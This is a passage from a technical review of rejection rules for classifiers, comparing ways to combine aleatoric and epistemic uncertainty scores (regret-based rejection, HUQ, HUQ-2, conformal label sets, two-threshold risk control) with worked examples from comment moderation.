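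*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys two kinds of rejection that match these two failures. Ambiguity rejection withholds predictions near the boundary between classes, where more than one label is plausible. Novelty rejection withholds predictions for inputs far from the training data. In the paper's example, a line separates two groups of points. Ambiguity rejection removes a band along the line, and novelty rejection removes everything far from both groups. Ambiguity rejection alone would accept a point that is far from both the groups and the line.

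The two kinds of rejection can also call for different responses. An ambiguous case can go to an expert, who may have information the model lacks, such as the results of further medical tests. A novel case suggests a gap in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that uses novelty rejection to avoid predictions for patients younger than those in its training set. Collecting data on younger patients could remove the need for those rejections.

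This third reason is weaker than it looks. A site can reject comments using one threshold on the total uncertainty, then compare the two parts to decide where to send each rejected comment. This requires separate scores but not a rectangular acceptance region. The acceptance rule has to change only if the two responses differ in net benefit, for instance because a label for a novel comment also helps to train the next model.

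### Rejection by regret

A site might instead want to avoid only the errors that a better-informed model would not make. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) defines a loss function for this aim. The penalty for a prediction is the system's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor on the same example, and the penalty for a rejection is a constant c.

For a given input, the expected payment is r_E(x) for predicting and c for rejecting. The system pays the least by accepting exactly when

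$$r_E(x)\le c$$

Regret excludes the aleatoric part of the error because even the best possible predictor would make it. With c = 0.05, the system accepts the joke, which has no regret, and rejects the slang. It would also accept a comment on which raters split 55 to 45, even though the prediction would be wrong 45% of the time.

Using an epistemic threshold alone makes sense when rejected inputs go to someone who sees the same input and faces the same ambiguity. A moderator with no further context cannot do better than 45% on that comment either, so sending it on wastes the moderator's time. But this threshold is unsuitable for a site that has promised a 5% error rate, because it does not limit aleatoric errors.

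The result also shows what some standard measures of epistemic uncertainty are useful for. Under squared loss, the regret equals the variance of the plausible models' predictions. Under log loss, it equals the mutual information between the label and the model, a common measure of how much the models disagree.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated regression problems, with 3,000 trials for various training set sizes. Each trial used noisy data from a random cubic curve, with noise that grew from left to right. Rejecting by regret gave the lowest average regret across coverages at every training set size. Rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well with few examples, because most of the total was epistemic, but became more like rejecting by noise alone as examples were added. The simulation scored the rules on regret and used a model of the correct form, so it illustrates the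 theorem but provides little evidence about neural networks.

A site may care about both aims, with a cap α on selective risk and a cap γ on the average regret among accepted predictions. This looks like a job for two thresholds, but Paplhám and colleagues proved that, if the scores have no ties, the rule with the most coverage still uses one threshold on a weighted sum:

$$(1-\lambda)\,r_A(x)+\lambda\,r_E(x)\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1$$

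To see why, put a price v on using up the risk budget and a price w on using up the regret budget. Accepting an input adds to coverage, uses r − α of the first budget and uses r_E − γ of the second. It is worthwhile when v(r − α) + w(r_E − γ) ≤ 1. Collecting terms gives

$$v\,r_A(x)+(v+w)\,r_E(x)\ \le\ 1+v\alpha+w\gamma$$

which is a straight line in the plot. If the regret cap has no effect, w is zero and the two parts count equally. If only the regret cap matters, v is zero and the aleatoric part disappears. A rectangle would be the right shape if the site limited each part for every single comment, instead of on average.

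### Comparing total, aleatoric and epistemic scores

Hofman and colleagues compared the three kinds of score with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each of the 20 trees served as one plausible model. One dataset, CoverType, asks for the type of forest on a piece of land, given map data. The other, Poker Hand, asks for the rank of a hand of five cards. They sorted 10,000 test examples by each score and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. These are averages over three runs:

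| Score used for rejection | CoverType | Poker Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Aleatoric | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Epistemic | 0.233 | 0.193 |

Total uncertainty did best on both datasets, as expected from the exchange argument. The choice of formula mattered about as much as the choice of component. On CoverType, a total score based on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, had an area of 0.234. This was worse than the aleatoric score in the table, which uses the formula for counting errors.

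Poker Hand also shows that the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can be misleading. The five cards determine the type of hand, so a perfectly informed model would never err and the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Yet adding the forest's aleatoric estimate to its epistemic one considerably improved the ranking of predictions, so the aleatoric estimate must have contained information about what the forest had failed to learn.

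Hofman and colleagues' results favoured the diagonal over either score alone, but they did not test it against a rectangle, which sets a separate threshold on each score. They also warn that the theory assumes the scores reflect the expected loss at each input, and that poor estimates make the ranking less reliable.

### Can current methods separate the two?

Two thresholds can catch different errors only if their scores rank inputs differently. The Spearman rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings are, and is 1 if they are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.

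Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and trained them on the same type of network. Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible predictions, and a standard formula splits their total uncertainty into average entropy (aleatoric) and disagreement among the predictions (epistemic). On ImageNet, the correlation between the two terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

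Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the model therefore has fewer of them to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and attribute the rest to the formulas. Combining two separate methods, the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network, gave a much lower correlation of 0.15.

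The distance was the best of the methods at telling slightly corrupted images from clean ones, but it had been tuned on corruptions of exactly that strength, and it lost this advantage when they became one step stronger. It was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed, which helps separate the two uncertainties. But it was the worst score for rejecting errors among ordinary test images, so it would be a poor replacement for the softmax score. Another method based on distance in feature space was the worst at detecting corrupted images.

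Paplhám and colleagues dispute that a high correlation proves failure. They used image datasets with many human labels per image and treated the spread of those labels as the truth, which let them compute both parts of the risk directly. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the true parts had a correlation of 0.87 because the networks made most of their avoidable errors on images that people also found ambiguous. A correlation of 0.93 between the estimates on CIFAR-10 is therefore unsurprising. Their objection is weaker for ImageNet, where the correlation between the true parts seems to be much lower.

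They also measured whether separate estimates help to limit risk and regret together. On most of their datasets, they couldn't tell clearly because the true risk and the regret ranked images so similarly. The rankings differed enough on two datasets, one of pig photographs and one of trees. The researchers scored each of 14 methods by its distance from the best achievable trade-offs, where 0 is perfect and 1 matches a random ordering. For the typical method, the best weighted sum of its two estimates reduced this distance by only 4% on the pig dataset and 9% on the tree dataset compared with its best single estimate, leaving distances of 0.40 and 0.28. Even these results favor the weighted sums, because the researchers chose the weights on the test data.

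Epistemic uncertainty also worked poorly for deciding which data to collect. On a group of datasets that includes the pigs and trees, Paplhám and colleagues used true regret to choose which new images to label, and the retrained networks were usually no better than those retrained with randomly chosen images. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent age, regret did beat random choice, but standard scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better still. High regret means the model is wrong about an image, but labelling that image won't necessarily teach the model much about others.

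### What the correlation means for a second threshold

Suppose a site rejects a comment if either score places it in the most uncertain tenth. If the two rankings behave like a pair of correlated normal variables, the overlap is roughly this:

| Rank correlation | Share of one score's top tenth that is also in the other's | Comments rejected in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 19.0% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 18.5% |
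| 0.78 | 56% | 14.4% |
| 0.93 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10.0% |

At 0.93, the second threshold adds only 2.5 percentage points of rejections. The site could reject that many more comments by tightening the first threshold slightly, and would have one fewer threshold to choose and certify. The stated reason for a rejection also becomes unreliable, since most comments flagged as novel are also flagged as ambiguous. Present evidence therefore gives little reason to split one ensemble's output into two parts and set a threshold on each. A softmax score and a distance are a more promising pair, because they measure different things about the input.

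A second score is useful only if it finds errors among the comments that the softmax score accepts. A low correlation between the two scores doesn't show this, since random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero with the softmax score. In the running sample, the first 700 comments contain 20 errors. If distance were irrelevant, the 50 of them farthest from the training data would contain one or two of those errors. If they contain eight, a distance threshold removes 40% of the accepted errors while rejecting 7% of the accepted comments.

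This check can miss the main benefit of a distance threshold, which is rejecting unfamiliar comments. A held-out set from the same source as the training data contains few of these, so the threshold may have almost nothing to reject there but still be useful when later comments contain a new kind of slang.

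## Setting separate thresholds from ranked scores

A site has few held-out errors on unfamiliar comments for choosing a distance threshold, so the simplest procedure sets the threshold at a percentile of the distances instead.

### A percentile gate for unfamiliar inputs

The site computes the distance score for each comment in a held-out set of ordinary comments and sets τ_E at the 95th percentile of those scores. It rejects any new comment whose distance score is above τ_E as unfamiliar and judges the rest by their softmax scores. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) call this rule "reject-or-classify" and describe it as the usual way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

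The gate needs no labels, and the site knows in advance that it will reject about 5% of ordinary comments. Its benefit depends on how the new comments differ from ordinary ones. If 10% of next month's comments contain new slang and 80% of those lie above τ_E, the gate will reject 12.5% of all comments. If the network's features for the slang resemble those of familiar words, the gate will miss it.

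The site can also set the softmax threshold τ_A at a percentile. To accept 80% of ordinary comments overall, it must accept 80 of every 95 that pass the gate, so it sets τ_A at the 84th percentile of the softmax scores for only the comments that passed.

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty*, used two thresholds in this order for forecasting. Their system rejects an input if its Mahalanobis distance from the training data is too large, and then if the estimated variance of the forecast error is too large. They tested the thresholds separately and together on ETTm2, a set of readings from power transformers. These are the average absolute errors of one forecasting model:

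| Rule | 192 steps ahead | 336 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.234 | 0.294 |
| Distance threshold only | 0.223 | 0.279 |
| Variance threshold only | 0.208 | 0.275 |
| Both | 0.201 | 0.262 |

The two thresholds together rejected 10% of inputs. If Feng and colleagues kept the same threshold values when testing each one alone, each rejected fewer inputs, and part of the gain from using both came from rejecting more. A fairer test would tighten the variance threshold until it rejected 10% by itself. Rejecting more inputs also had diminishing returns. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, rejecting 10% of inputs reduced the error from 0.169 to 0.144, and rejecting 16% reduced it to 0.137.

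### Unified uncertainty calibration

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz raise three objections to the gate. It uses only the epistemic score, so it can reject an unusual input that is easy to classify. It also rejects every input above τ_E with complete confidence, whether the score is just over the threshold or far beyond it. Finally, it cannot correct an epistemic score that grows too slowly or has different units from the classifier's outputs.

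The last objection has little force against a percentile, which depends only on the order of the scores. Units matter once a method compares the two scores with each other, as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's own method does. It treats "unfamiliar" as one more class:

1. Set τ_E at the 95th percentile of the epistemic scores on a labelled held-out set.
2. Replace the labels of the 5% of examples above τ_E with a new class, "unfamiliar".
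3. Fit a curve g that turns the epistemic score into a raw output for the new class, so that the revised labels become as probable as possible.
4. For a new input, apply the softmax function to the ordinary class outputs and g(u_E(x)) together, and reject the input if "unfamiliar" has the highest probability.

Suppose a comment has raw outputs of 5 for "harmless" and 1 for "toxic", and its distance gives g = 3. The probabilities are 0.87 for "harmless", 0.02 for "toxic" and 0.12 for rejection, so the system accepts the comment as harmless. A second comment at the same distance has outputs of 2 and 1. Its probabilities are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the system rejects it. The distance needed for rejection rises with the classifier's confidence, whereas the gate would treat both comments alike.

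This flexibility can help or hurt. For unfamiliar inputs, which the system should always reject, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prove that the new method's advantage is the share that it alone rejects minus the share that the gate alone rejects. The new method can wrongly accept an unfamiliar input when the classifier is very confident, because a strong class output can now override a large distance. For ordinary inputs, where they count every rejection as an error, the advantage is the share that only the new method accepts and classifies correctly, minus the share that only the gate accepts and classifies correctly. This second formula is right, but their commentary on it reverses the direction.

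They tested both rules on a classifier trained on ImageNet, using four epistemic scores. One is based on the network's largest raw output. Another, ASH, simplifies the network's features before scoring them. The other two are the Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the nearest held-out images. The table shows error rates in percent, first for the gate and then for unified calibration:

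| Test images | Largest output | ASH | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 25.2 → 25.4 | 25.8 → 25.8 | 34.1 → 33.6 | 27.4 → 27.1 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 67.7 → 68.2 | 69.7 → 69.9 | 77.1 → 77.3 | 72.7 → 73.7 |
| NINCO (new classes, similar images) | 77.2 → 75.0 | 67.6 → 66.2 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
| iNaturalist (new classes, easier to distinguish) | 51.8 → 48.3 | 15.9 → 15.7 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |

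Unified calibration usually helped on images from new classes, by up to 7.4 points, but slightly increased errors on corrupted images of known classes. The choice of score mattered much more. On iNaturalist, the gate's error rate was 58.5% with nearest neighbours and 15.9% with ASH.

The Mahalanobis column needs some caution because the gate's error rate with this score was 24.9% on the half of the ImageNet validation images used to set τ_E but 34.1% on the other half. The classifier should be about equally accurate on both halves, so the gate probably rejected at least nine percentage points more of the new images than the intended 5%. A likely cause is that images used to build the score had smaller distances, a problem that separate data splits prevent. The gate's tendency to reject too many images may also explain some of its success on NINCO, whose images it should reject.

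These error rates count rejected ordinary images as errors, so none of them is a selective risk. The method also sets no limit on the error rate among accepted predictions.

### How HUQ turns two scores into one ranking

Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ) replaces the scores with ranks. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues developed it for tasks such as toxicity detection, where ambiguous texts cause many errors and distance scores alone often do badly (*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, 2023).

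Raw thresholds for different scores are hard to compare. In Feng and colleagues' forecasts 336 steps ahead, raising the rejection rate from 2% to 16% lowered the distance threshold from 25.4 to 21.7 but the variance threshold only from 0.9892 to 0.9869. Ranking puts both scores on one scale but discards the size of the gaps between values, so the most distant comment gets the same rank whether it is slightly or much farther out than the next.

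Let k_E(x) and k_A(x) be the ranks of an input's epistemic and aleatoric scores within a reference dataset, with higher ranks for higher uncertainty. HUQ uses two cuts, s_E and s_A. An input is familiar if k_E(x) ≤ s_E. A familiar input is ambiguous if k_A(x) > s_A. The final score is

$$u_{\text{HUQ}}(x)=\begin{cases}k_A^{\text{fam}}(x) & \text{if familiar and not ambiguous}\\[2pt] k_A(x) & \text{if familiar and ambiguous}\\[2pt] (1-w)\,k_E(x)+w\,k_A(x) & \text{if not familiar}\end{cases}$$

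where k_A^fam(x) is the aleatoric rank among familiar examples only. There are fewer of these, so familiar and unambiguous inputs get low scores, which reflects the view that their predictions are the most trustworthy. Familiar but ambiguous inputs get their full aleatoric rank. For all other inputs, the weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the aleatoric rank counts. Vazhentsev and colleagues keep it in the mixture because a network can often generalize to unfamiliar inputs, so its softmax output still carries some information there.

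A grid search tries 11 weights from 0 to 1, epistemic cuts at the 0th, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th percentiles, and aleatoric cuts at the 90th, 95th and 100th. Of the 165 combinations, it selects the one with the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve on a held-out fifth of the training data.

The percentiles come from the training data, so they are unreliable for new inputs. A cut at the 20th percentile of training distances may classify far fewer than 20% of new comments as familiar, and many ordinary comments may exceed the aleatoric cut. A site could take the percentiles from recent unlabelled comments instead.

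### A worked example

Suppose the reference set has 100 comments, with s_E = 20, s_A = 90 and w = 0.5. These are the scores of five comments:

| Comment | Epistemic rank | Aleatoric rank | Case | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 60 | Familiar, not ambiguous | about 12 |
| B | 15 | 95 | Familiar, ambiguous | 95 |
| C | 60 | 95 | Not familiar | 77.5 |
| D | 95 | 30 | Not familiar | 62.5 |
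| E | 95 | 95 | Not familiar | 95 |

Only 20 comments are familiar, so A scores about 12 (60% of 20) if the familiar comments' softmax scores are distributed like those of the other comments. A familiar comment scores at most 20 unless its aleatoric rank is above 90, in which case it scores at least 91.

Comment D is farther from the training data than almost any other comment, yet a final threshold of 70 would accept it. Accepting it can be right if comments like D are usually classified correctly, since a single score is optimal when it ranks inputs by conditional risk. But a site that wants to reject every very unfamiliar comment needs a separate threshold on unfamiliarity, because HUQ can accept such comments.

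The comparison between B and C is harder to defend. Both comments have the same aleatoric rank, but C gets a lower score, and so looks safer, because it is farther from the training data.

A plain weighted sum of ranks avoids this, since raising either rank never lowers the score. HUQ becomes such a sum when the epistemic cut is zero and no input counts as familiar. In experiments with the language model ELECTRA, the grid search selected a cut of zero on at least three of eight datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that the weight affected the results more than either cut did.

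Unlike the thresholds τ_E and τ_A, the cuts s_E and s_A only determine how HUQ orders comments. The site still has to choose a threshold on the final score, which determines whether a comment beyond one or both percentiles is accepted. The grid search has no target risk α or failure probability δ, and a small area does not guarantee a particular error rate at any coverage. To cap the risk, the site needs a separate guarantee based on labels that the search has not used.

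### How well HUQ works

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ with two language models, ELECTRA and BERT, on eight datasets. Five contained toxic or hateful text, and the other three covered news topics, film reviews and product reviews. The researchers trained each model five times with different random seeds. For the epistemic score, they tried the Mahalanobis distance and two related methods. Robust density estimation uses a separate covariance matrix for each class and reduces the influence of outliers. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates the density of training examples around an input.

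The table shows areas under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA with DDU. Lower areas are better, but they can be compared only within a row. The last column shows how easily a classifier could tell a dataset's test texts from its training texts.

| Dataset | Softmax | DDU | HUQ | Reduction from the better single score | Train-test difference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 4.4% | 0.02 |
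| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 76.3 | 63.9 | 10.0% | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 170.7 | 110.1 | 1.8% | 0.69 |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 915.5 | 870.2 | 1.9% | 0.35 |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 385.6 | 379.4 | 0.2% | 0.66 |
| 20 News Groups | 433.4 | 398.2 | 371.4 | 6.7% | 0.08 |
| SST-5 | 446.1 | 448.1 | 429.3 | 3.8% | 0.00 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,711 | 3,514 | 0.4% | 0.75 |

HUQ beat both of its components in 35 of 48 comparisons. It did best with DDU and ELECTRA, beating both on all eight datasets. With DDU and BERT, it beat both on five. With the Mahalanobis distance, it did so on six datasets for each model, and with robust density estimation, on four for ELECTRA and six for BERT. Many differences were smaller than the variation between random seeds. For example, on ToxiGen with BERT, robust density estimation had an area of 72.7 and HUQ had 72.6, while the standard deviations were about 3.

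Sometimes the second score alone accounted for nearly all of HUQ's improvement. On ParaDetox with ELECTRA, replacing the softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance cut the area from 27.2 to 11.8, and HUQ lowered it only slightly further, to 11.3. Swapping softmax for entropy as the aleatoric score made almost no difference except on SST-5, where softmax was two or three percent better.

The strongest competitor was a deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks. It was often slightly better than HUQ, and on ImplicitHate and Amazon it was the only method that clearly beat softmax. HUQ did better on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5. The ensemble required 400% more computation, while Vazhentsev and colleagues report that HUQ added less than 5% to prediction time.

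### Smaller gains under a train-test shift

The gains tended to be smaller where the training and test texts were easier to tell apart, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 across the eight datasets. On the four datasets with the largest measured difference, DDU alone did worse than softmax, and on Jigsaw and Amazon it did much worse. It seems likely that DDU ranked errors badly on these datasets, so HUQ had little to gain from it. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead suggest that errors under such a shift come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, which the epistemic score already handles well, but their results do not fit this explanation.

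The measure of shift is also questionable. The F1 score combines the share of test texts the classifier finds with the share of its "test" labels that are correct, so it depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. The Amazon experiment sampled about 20,700 reviews for training and had 29,600 for testing. If the comparison used those reviews, labelling them all "test" would already give an F1 score of 0.74, almost the same as the reported 0.75. On Twitter, the researchers built the test set from tweets on which annotators disagreed, so part of that shift is greater ambiguity. Eight datasets are too few to establish the link, but it is worth checking on others.

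Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), who did not develop HUQ, tested it in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*. They trained a multilingual model to distinguish simple from complex sentences and compared HUQ, based on the Mahalanobis distance, with other uncertainty scores. Within the training domain, HUQ consistently worked well for ranking errors and choosing which inputs to reject. Its scores worked poorly as probabilities, which is unsurprising because a rank of 95 out of 100 doesn't mean a 95% chance of error.

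The plain softmax score was also hard to beat. Rejecting the 10% of sentences with the highest softmax uncertainty raised the average F1 score across the two classes from 0.81 to 0.85. When Khallaf and Sharoff applied the same model to encyclopedia articles and simplified news, the gains from rejection were smaller and less stable. Rejecting by some distance-based scores even made the remaining predictions worse on average. Monte Carlo dropout scores, which are based on repeated predictions with random units switched off, held up better.

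They also found a larger computational overhead for HUQ than its developers had. HUQ took about 5.8 seconds for each of the five test splits, compared with 1.6 seconds for softmax and 21 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout.

### HUQ-2 and its constant

In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) object that HUQ can rank a familiar, ambiguous input above an unfamiliar one near the boundary between classes, as with comments B and C. They also object to combining ranks from different subsets. For example, comment A's rank of 12 among 20 familiar comments is compared directly with ranks among all 100.

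Their replacement, HUQ-2, has no cuts. It uses one formula for every input:

$$u_{\text{HUQ-2}}(x)=(1-w)\,k_E^{\,2}\Big(1-\frac{k_A}{cN}\Big)+w\,k_A^{\,2}\Big(1-\frac{k_E}{cN}\Big)$$

N is the number of held-out examples, and c is a constant equal to 1, 2 or 3. Squaring gives the highest ranks more influence. Each bracket reduces one term when the other rank is high, and a larger c weakens this reduction. Both w and c are chosen by a search on labelled validation data.

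With N = 100 and w = 0.5, the five comments get these scores:

| Comment | Epistemic rank | Aleatoric rank | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 60 | 1,575 | 1,744 | 1,800 |
| B | 15 | 95 | 3,841 | 4,233 | 4,364 |
| C | 60 | 95 | 1,895 | 4,104 | 4,840 |
| D | 95 | 30 | 3,181 | 4,072 | 4,369 |
| E | 95 | 95 | 451 | 4,738 | 6,167 |

Comment E is among the most uncertain on both scores. With c = 2, its score is

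$$95^2\Big(1-\frac{95}{200}\Big)=9{,}025\times0.525\approx4{,}738$$

which is the highest of the five. With c = 1, the bracket shrinks to 0.05 and the score falls to 451. That is below the score of a comment ranked 25th on both measures, which gets 469. The system would accept E at almost any useful threshold, and an input ranked 100th on both would score exactly zero. A poor choice of constant therefore lets through the worst inputs.

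The original complaint also still partly applies. With c = 2, comment B still scores above C, even though C is less familiar and equally ambiguous. Of the three constants, only c = 3 puts the two comments in the expected order.

The validation search may fail to rule out a bad constant. If the two rankings were unrelated, only two or three comments in 1,000 would be in the top 5% on both, so misranking them would hardly change the area under the curve. The search could then choose c = 1 because it improves the order of the other comments. Leaving c = 1 out of the search would prevent the worst of these failures, and a weighted sum of ranks would avoid the problem altogether.

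### Results on medical texts

The HUQ-2 experiments covered three tasks based on medical records: predicting hospital deaths, assigning one of 363 diagnoses to outpatient visits, and assigning several diagnosis codes to a hospital stay. Five much smaller datasets concerned depression and anxiety. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how well each score ordered predictions for rejection, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is a random one. These results cover rejection rates up to 50%, and the last two rows use whichever of three epistemic scores gave the best result on each task:

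| Score | Hospital deaths | Outpatient diagnoses | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Best Monte Carlo dropout score | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Best HUQ version | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best HUQ-2 version | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

HUQ-2 was best only for the diagnosis codes. Monte Carlo dropout was slightly better for hospital deaths, though HUQ-2 did better when the comparison included rejection rates above 50%. The original HUQ was best for outpatient visits, where rejecting the 40% of visits it ranked most uncertain raised accuracy by 15%. The Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance on that task, so the combination can be useful even when one common epistemic score fails, provided another works.

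Across all eight datasets and three epistemic scores, HUQ-2 beat HUQ in 13 comparisons, lost in nine and tied in two. Most of these comparisons involve the depression and anxiety datasets, which have only 190 to 557 people each, and the standard deviations there were often larger than the differences between the two methods. On two of the anxiety datasets, the Mahalanobis distance alone was best. On one of those two, every version of HUQ and HUQ-2 did worse than a random order. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on that dataset, so its outputs gave little basis for ranking its predictions.

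For tasks with several codes per patient, the system can also reject individual codes instead of whole records, which increased accuracy considerably. In that experiment, the search chose settings that made both hybrids identical to the ordinary probability score, so the second kind of uncertainty had no effect. Rejecting more than about 10% of the codes reduced the F1 score because the system discarded too many correct diagnoses.

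Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that neither hybrid guarantees a high score for every wrong prediction. Both require labelled validation data, which a percentile-based gate does not need.

### Empty and double label sets

Conformal prediction, which builds sets of plausible labels, can distinguish the two kinds of rejection without a separate threshold for each. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) worked this out for two classes in *Classification with Reject Option*. The method measures how strange a new comment would look with each label. The p-value for a label is roughly the share of held-out examples that look at least as strange, and the set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε.

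With ε = 0.05, there are three possible outcomes:

| p-value for "harmless" | p-value for "toxic" | Label set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | Harmless | Accept |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | Harmless, toxic | Reject as ambiguous |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | Empty | Reject as novel |

An empty set means that neither label fits the comment, and a double set means that both do. However, the set a comment gets depends on ε. If the site raises ε to 0.25, the second comment's set contains only "harmless" and the system accepts it. At ε = 0.4, the set is empty and the same comment counts as novel.

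The level ε is the error rate of the sets, not of the accepted predictions. An empty set is always wrong and a double set is always right, so if σ is the error rate among single-label sets,

$$\varepsilon=P(\text{empty})+\sigma\,P(\text{single})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma=\frac{\varepsilon-P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}$$

This σ is the selective risk. If 1% of sets are empty and 50% contain one label, a level of 5% gives a selective risk of 8%. The double sets keep the overall error rate low but don't give the user an answer. A site can estimate σ for a new batch without new labels by putting the batch's shares of empty and single sets into the formula.

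The equation is exact for a version of the method that learns each true label before making the next prediction and breaks ties at random. A site with one fixed held-out set needs a margin for sampling error. To keep the sets' error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the method at the stricter level

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

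where n is the number of held-out examples. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the stricter level is about 1.1%. With 500 examples it would be negative, so this margin could not support a 5% level at all.

Their bound on selective risk incorrectly uses the stricter level in the numerator. The numerator should be ε, because the margin shows only that the sets' error rate is below ε. If 80% of sets contain one label and none is empty, the correct bound is 6.3%, but their formula gives 1.4%. The average error rate at the stricter level is about 1.1%, so a bound based on that figure would fail for roughly half of held-out samples.

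Whether an empty set means that a comment is novel depends on how the method measures strangeness. If it uses one minus the softmax probability of the label, a comment with a probability near one half looks moderately strange with either label. In the running sample, where the classifier errs on 11% of comments, such a comment can get both labels if ε is below 11% and an empty set if ε is above it. The empty sets therefore go to ambiguous comments, while unfamiliar comments with confident predictions still get a single label.

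Distances to each class fit the interpretation better, because an input far from both classes looks strange with either label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested the distance to the nearest example with the same label on chemical data, using 100 training examples and 200 predictions in each of 100 repetitions. At most about 40% of the sets contained exactly one label at any ε, so the method had to reject at least about 60% of inputs. Some rejection rates occurred at two values of ε. In those cases, the researchers recommend the smaller ε, which gives the lower error rate.

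## Controlling risk with two thresholds at once

A site that sets both τ_E and τ_A accepts a comment only if both scores are low enough. The target risk still applies to a single number, the error rate among the comments that pass both thresholds:

$$R(\tau_E,\tau_A)=P\big(f(X)\ne Y\ \big|\ u_E(X)\le\tau_E,\ u_A(X)\le\tau_A\big)$$

Checking each threshold separately does not control the error rate among comments that pass both. Suppose each threshold alone accepts 800 of 1,000 comments with 36 errors, a rate of 4.5%. If 650 comments pass both thresholds, including all 36 errors, the error rate among those comments is 5.5%.

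The site should instead count errors among the comments that pass both thresholds. If it fixes both thresholds before looking at the labels, the exact binomial bound applies as it does for one threshold, because acceptance still depends only on the input. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, prove this for a language model that judges whether answers are correct. The model first judges from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again under a second threshold.

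A second threshold therefore doesn't weaken the statistical guarantee if the pair is fixed. The difficulty is choosing the pair. The site can merge the scores so that only one threshold remains, fix τ_E without using labels and then calibrate τ_A, or search over pairs and correct for the search.

### Merging the scores

To merge the scores, the site fits a formula such as HUQ on one labelled set, then calibrates a single threshold on another. The threshold can have any of the guarantees available for a single score, provided the calibration labels were not used to fit the formula.

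*FUSE* (2026) merges epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in this way for models that handle both images and text. However, it chooses the threshold based on observed risk, and its theorem controls the true risk only up to an estimation error, so the true risk can exceed the target.

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment tested whether merging helps. It was a small test, with one network trained once on CIFAR-10, and it compared five scores:

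- the softmax score
- entropy
- the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class
- a combination of softmax and entropy
- a combination of all three

The two combinations come from logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an error from a weighted sum. The weights were fitted on 1,000 images, 76 of which were misclassified.

With 21 thresholds per score and three sizes of calibration set, there were 315 rules. Gogulapati applied a Bonferroni correction over all of them at δ = 0.05. The table shows the share of test images accepted at a 5% target:

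| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images | Errors in the 5,000 lowest-scoring test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% | 8 |
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% | 8 |
| Distance | None certified | None certified | 61.96% | 48 |
| Softmax and entropy | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% | 8 |
| All three | None certified | 67.67% | 80.61% | 34 |

Adding distance made the results worse at every sample size. With 1,000 images, the three-part combination accepted about four percentage points fewer images than entropy and had a slightly higher test error rate (2.21% versus 2.05%). At a 10% target the two were almost equal, but the classifier misclassified only 7.08% of test images, so accepting every image would have met that target.

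The result with 250 images was partly luck. After the correction for 315 rules, a rule can be certified at 5% risk only if it accepts at least 171 images with no errors, or 220 with one error. At about 70% coverage, entropy accepted about 175 calibration images, so it could pass only if all of them were classified correctly. At the error rates seen on the test set, 175 accepted images would all be correct about 34% of the time with entropy and 6% of the time with the three-part combination.

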